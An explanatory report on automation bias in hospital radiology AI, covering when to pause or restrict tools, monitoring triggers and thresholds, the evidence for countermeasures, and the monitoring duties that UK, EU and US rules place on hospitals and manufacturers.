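Restricting the AI is often better than removing it. In a hypothetical case from the Royal College, a tool for urgent head scans did not cover children, so a child with bleeding in the brain waited several hours for a report. The radiographer had noticed the abnormality but told nobody, assuming the AI would flag it. The hospital kept the tool for adults and sent every child's head scan to the top of the list.

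Pausing the AI entirely also has drawbacks. In the example of 4,000 scans, physicians without the AI would probably go back to missing about 52 clots rather than 46, or more if they had lost skill. But they would also accept about 18 fewer false flags, which matters because treatment for a clot can cause serious bleeding. The department could reasonably pause the AI or keep it running, but a more sensible response would be to hide its output for the new scanner and change how radiologists see it for the other scanners.

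Abruptly withdrawing an AI can leave staff unprepared to work without it. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *ECR* (2026), a hospital in southwest London used an AI to prioritize chest X-rays, and the share of patients who had a follow-up CT scan within the national target time rose from around 20% to nearly 50%. The average wait fell from about six days to three and a half. The hospital lost the tool when the funding ran out in 2025, and some trainees found that they could no longer report confidently. This account comes from a conference talk and includes no measurement of the trainees' accuracy. Still, a hospital should plan for pausing an AI before it needs to, with extra staff and a second reader for trainees.

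### Who decides, and on what thresholds

The hospital should choose its thresholds before rollout, when nobody has a result to defend yet. Amoei and colleagues want named people to have the power to pause a tool and the duty to order a new audit after any safety signal. The Royal College lets local governance meetings set audit frequency, sample size and thresholds in proportion to the clinical risk. Sergey Morozov, a consultant who also spoke at the congress, said a governance committee needs real authority, including the power to decommission an AI.

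A committee is too slow for an emergency, so one senior physician on duty should be able to pause the AI without committee approval. Restarting it should require a committee decision. The figures below are examples that a hospital would adjust to its own risks and number of cases.

| Trigger | Response | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| An unannounced update, or an unusual share of flagged scans | Rerun the test set within two working days | Monitoring lead |
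| A CUSUM alarm on physicians' misses among AI misses | Start a blind review within 30 days | Monitoring lead and independent reviewers |
| Physicians accept twice as many false flags as at baseline | Start the same review | Monitoring lead and independent reviewers |
| The review confirms a rise of more than 10 points in physicians' miss rate on AI misses | Change the display or restrict the AI | Governance committee |
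| A fault that could seriously harm the next patient | Pause the affected use immediately | Senior physician on duty |

In the Royal College's example of a threshold, disagreement between the AI and radiologists about collapsed lungs rises from 3% to 8% over two audits, which leads to a review of the affected cases and closer monitoring. A hospital concerned about automation bias should also respond to a fall from 8% to 3%.

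### How well the countermeasures work

Having physicians judge the case before they see the AI's output is the most direct remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. In the veterinary experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, it made radiologists less likely to follow the AI, whether the AI was wrong or right. This may be a net benefit in a department that relies too much on the AI, but it would make an overly skeptical department worse. The experiment also did not show whether the benefit lasts for months.

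Changing the alert threshold changes the AI's errors but not how much physicians rely on it. Suppose the department in the example lowers its threshold, so that the AI flags 30 of the 80 clots it used to miss but also produces 180 more false flags a year. If physicians treat the new flags like the old ones, they will find about 13 more clots and wrongly diagnose 72 more healthy patients. Lowering the threshold is therefore risky where physicians already accept too many false flags. Raising it would give them fewer false flags to accept but leave more clots unflagged.

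Recalibration works better when the problem lies in the AI itself. The Royal College reports that at the breast-screening site where an upgrade tripled the AI's recall rate, a new threshold brought the rate back to what clinicians expected and kept sensitivity high. After any such change, the hospital has to recalculate which cases count as AI misses. If it stored the AI's scores, it can do this for the baseline year without running the AI again.

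Displaying the AI's uncertainty seems more promising for errors of commission than for errors of omission. Stanford HAI reports that when the AI reports bleeding in the brain, uncertainty alerts from its monitoring system would improve accuracy at every prevalence studied. When the AI reports no bleeding and bleeding is rare, false alarms often outweigh the benefit. The researchers projected these results from the models' outputs and did not test how radiologists respond to the alerts.

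Experiments with physicians have had mixed results. In the trial of traffic-light ratings, physicians scored higher when the ratings appeared beside a language model's advice. But the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues saw the AI's probabilities and still did worse when it was uncertain. A probability alone may not help people who don't know how to combine it with their own reading.

Training has the weakest support. Qazi and colleagues found that wrong advice still misled AI-trained physicians. Amoei and colleagues cite a controlled trial that did not involve AI (Sherbino and colleagues, 2014), in which teaching medical students to stop and question their first diagnosis did not reduce their errors. The Royal College recommends simulated sessions where staff practice overriding wrong outputs. This is more specific than a general course, but no trial results support it.

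Penda Health's coaching campaign in Kenya showed that feedback can change behavior quickly, but it encouraged agreement with the AI. A department that relies too heavily on the AI needs regular feedback on disease that the AI missed and the physician could have found. This takes little effort to provide because the monitoring already identifies these cases. However, the Kenyan results are not evidence that it works, because that campaign had the opposite aim.

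The main evidence for scheduled reading without the AI is the Polish colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, whose results have several possible explanations. A hospital that tries any of these measures should introduce it at some sites before others, in random order, and measure again how often physicians miss the cases that the AI missed.

### Who has to monitor

Binding law mostly requires manufacturers to monitor their products. Hospitals have fewer duties, and none of the rules below requires them to track a specific measure of over-reliance.

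| | Binding on hospitals | Binding on manufacturers | Advice or voluntary programs for hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Support for staff AI literacy now; oversight and monitoring of high-risk AI devices from August 2028 | Surveillance under device law now; AI Act duties for high-risk devices from August 2028 | Guidance from professional societies |
| United Kingdom | Software inventory for imaging with ionizing radiation; risk management of health software in the English NHS | Surveillance after sale | Royal College guidance |
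| United States | Reports of deaths and serious injuries linked to devices | Reports of deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions | Joint Commission guidance; American College of Radiology programs |

#### Britain

The Royal College's guidance of March 2026 is the most practical of these documents, but it is professional advice. It divides monitoring into people (whether everyone uses the AI as intended), process (whether the AI analyzes all the relevant images and delivers results promptly) and product (whether it finds abnormalities accurately). The guidance also recommends that departments track how often the AI and radiologists disagree and assess the effect on patients.

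Over-reliance would belong under "people" in the Royal College's scheme, but the guidance gives no way to measure it. Its sample audit counts a case as a true negative whenever the AI and the report agree that nothing is wrong, so a finding missed by both counts as a success. A hospital can keep the scheme and add two measures under "people": the share of wrong AI outputs that physicians follow, and the share of cases missed by the AI that physicians also miss.

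Manufacturers are legally responsible for monitoring their devices after sale. Stricter British rules on this took effect in June 2025, although the Royal College's guidance gives October 2024. Under the clinical risk standard DCB0160, NHS organizations must also make sure that the supplier has a suitable surveillance system. The Royal College asks departments to report harmful incidents to the medicines and devices regulator, whether or not the supplier does.

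Manufacturers depend on users to report AI errors. Harvey estimated at the congress that radiologists who use AI see discrepancies in up to 5% to 10% of their radiology reports, yet very few of these discrepancies appear in the published safety data. A pilot project would let radiologists reject an AI finding from within the image archive. This would make reporting easier but would capture only the errors that radiologists notice.

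#### The European Union

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. Because this is a duty to make awareness possible, a manufacturer might try to meet it with little more than a warning and some training material.

Article 26 applies to organizations that use the AI, including hospitals. The European Commission's *Article 26* summarizes their duties, which include competent human oversight, monitoring and keeping logs for at least six months. A hospital that monitors over-reliance will need some of its records for much longer. Hospitals must also tell affected staff and their representatives that they are using the system.

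According to the text quoted by activeMind.legal, hospitals monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use". The manufacturer's instructions therefore affect what a hospital has to check, and a buyer can ask the manufacturer to include reliance measures in them. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that if using the system may put health or safety at risk, the hospital must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend the system.

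Article 72 requires manufacturers to run a monitoring system after sale, and this system can include data from hospitals. The European Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan.

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices in practice. In July 2026, the European Union amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, which delayed Articles 14 and 26 for AI in medical devices until August 2, 2028. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 72, but that article covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies medical devices as high-risk takes effect on the same day. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* notes that this rule concerns devices that need an outside conformity assessment, so the simplest devices can fall outside it.

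Many products will be exempt for longer. If a manufacturer sold the first unit of a model before August 2028, the new duties apply to that model only once its design changes significantly. A private hospital could therefore buy an older model in 2029 and have no duties under Article 26. For systems intended for public authorities, manufacturers and users must comply by August 2, 2030, even if the design has not changed. The Commission may also limit Article 14 where device law already protects patients equally well, but this power does not extend to Articles 26 or 72.

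Hospitals must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, though the amended law does not require them to guarantee any particular level. Meeting this duty gives a hospital no reason to assume that its physicians are protected from automation bias.

#### The United States

American hospitals must report to both the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the manufacturer when a medical device may have caused or contributed to a death. They must report serious injuries to the manufacturer. User error counts as a possible cause, so a death after a physician followed a wrong AI output can be reportable. But these reports cover individual events and will not reveal a gradual rise in misses that nobody noticed.

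The FDA's draft guidance from January 2025 encouraged manufacturers to plan how they will monitor AI devices in use. Later that year, the agency asked for public comment on measuring real-world performance, including how users interact with the AI. Neither document creates a duty for hospitals. Stanford HAI wants policymakers to consider requiring vendors to enable monitoring as a condition of deployment, which would at least give hospitals the data they need.

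The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published voluntary guidance with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. The guidance recommends continuous monitoring of AI quality and confidential reporting of safety events. The American College of Radiology has a voluntary recognition program for departments that use AI and a registry that compares AI results with radiologists' reports. Such a registry can detect an AI that is getting worse, but not findings that both the AI and the radiologist missed.

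Stanford HAI reports that the College is also developing an accreditation process for AI tools, and argues that the process should include real-time monitoring. Accreditation would be more useful to hospitals worried about automation bias if it also required a baseline from silent running and regular review of a random sample of cases that both the AI and the physician called negative.
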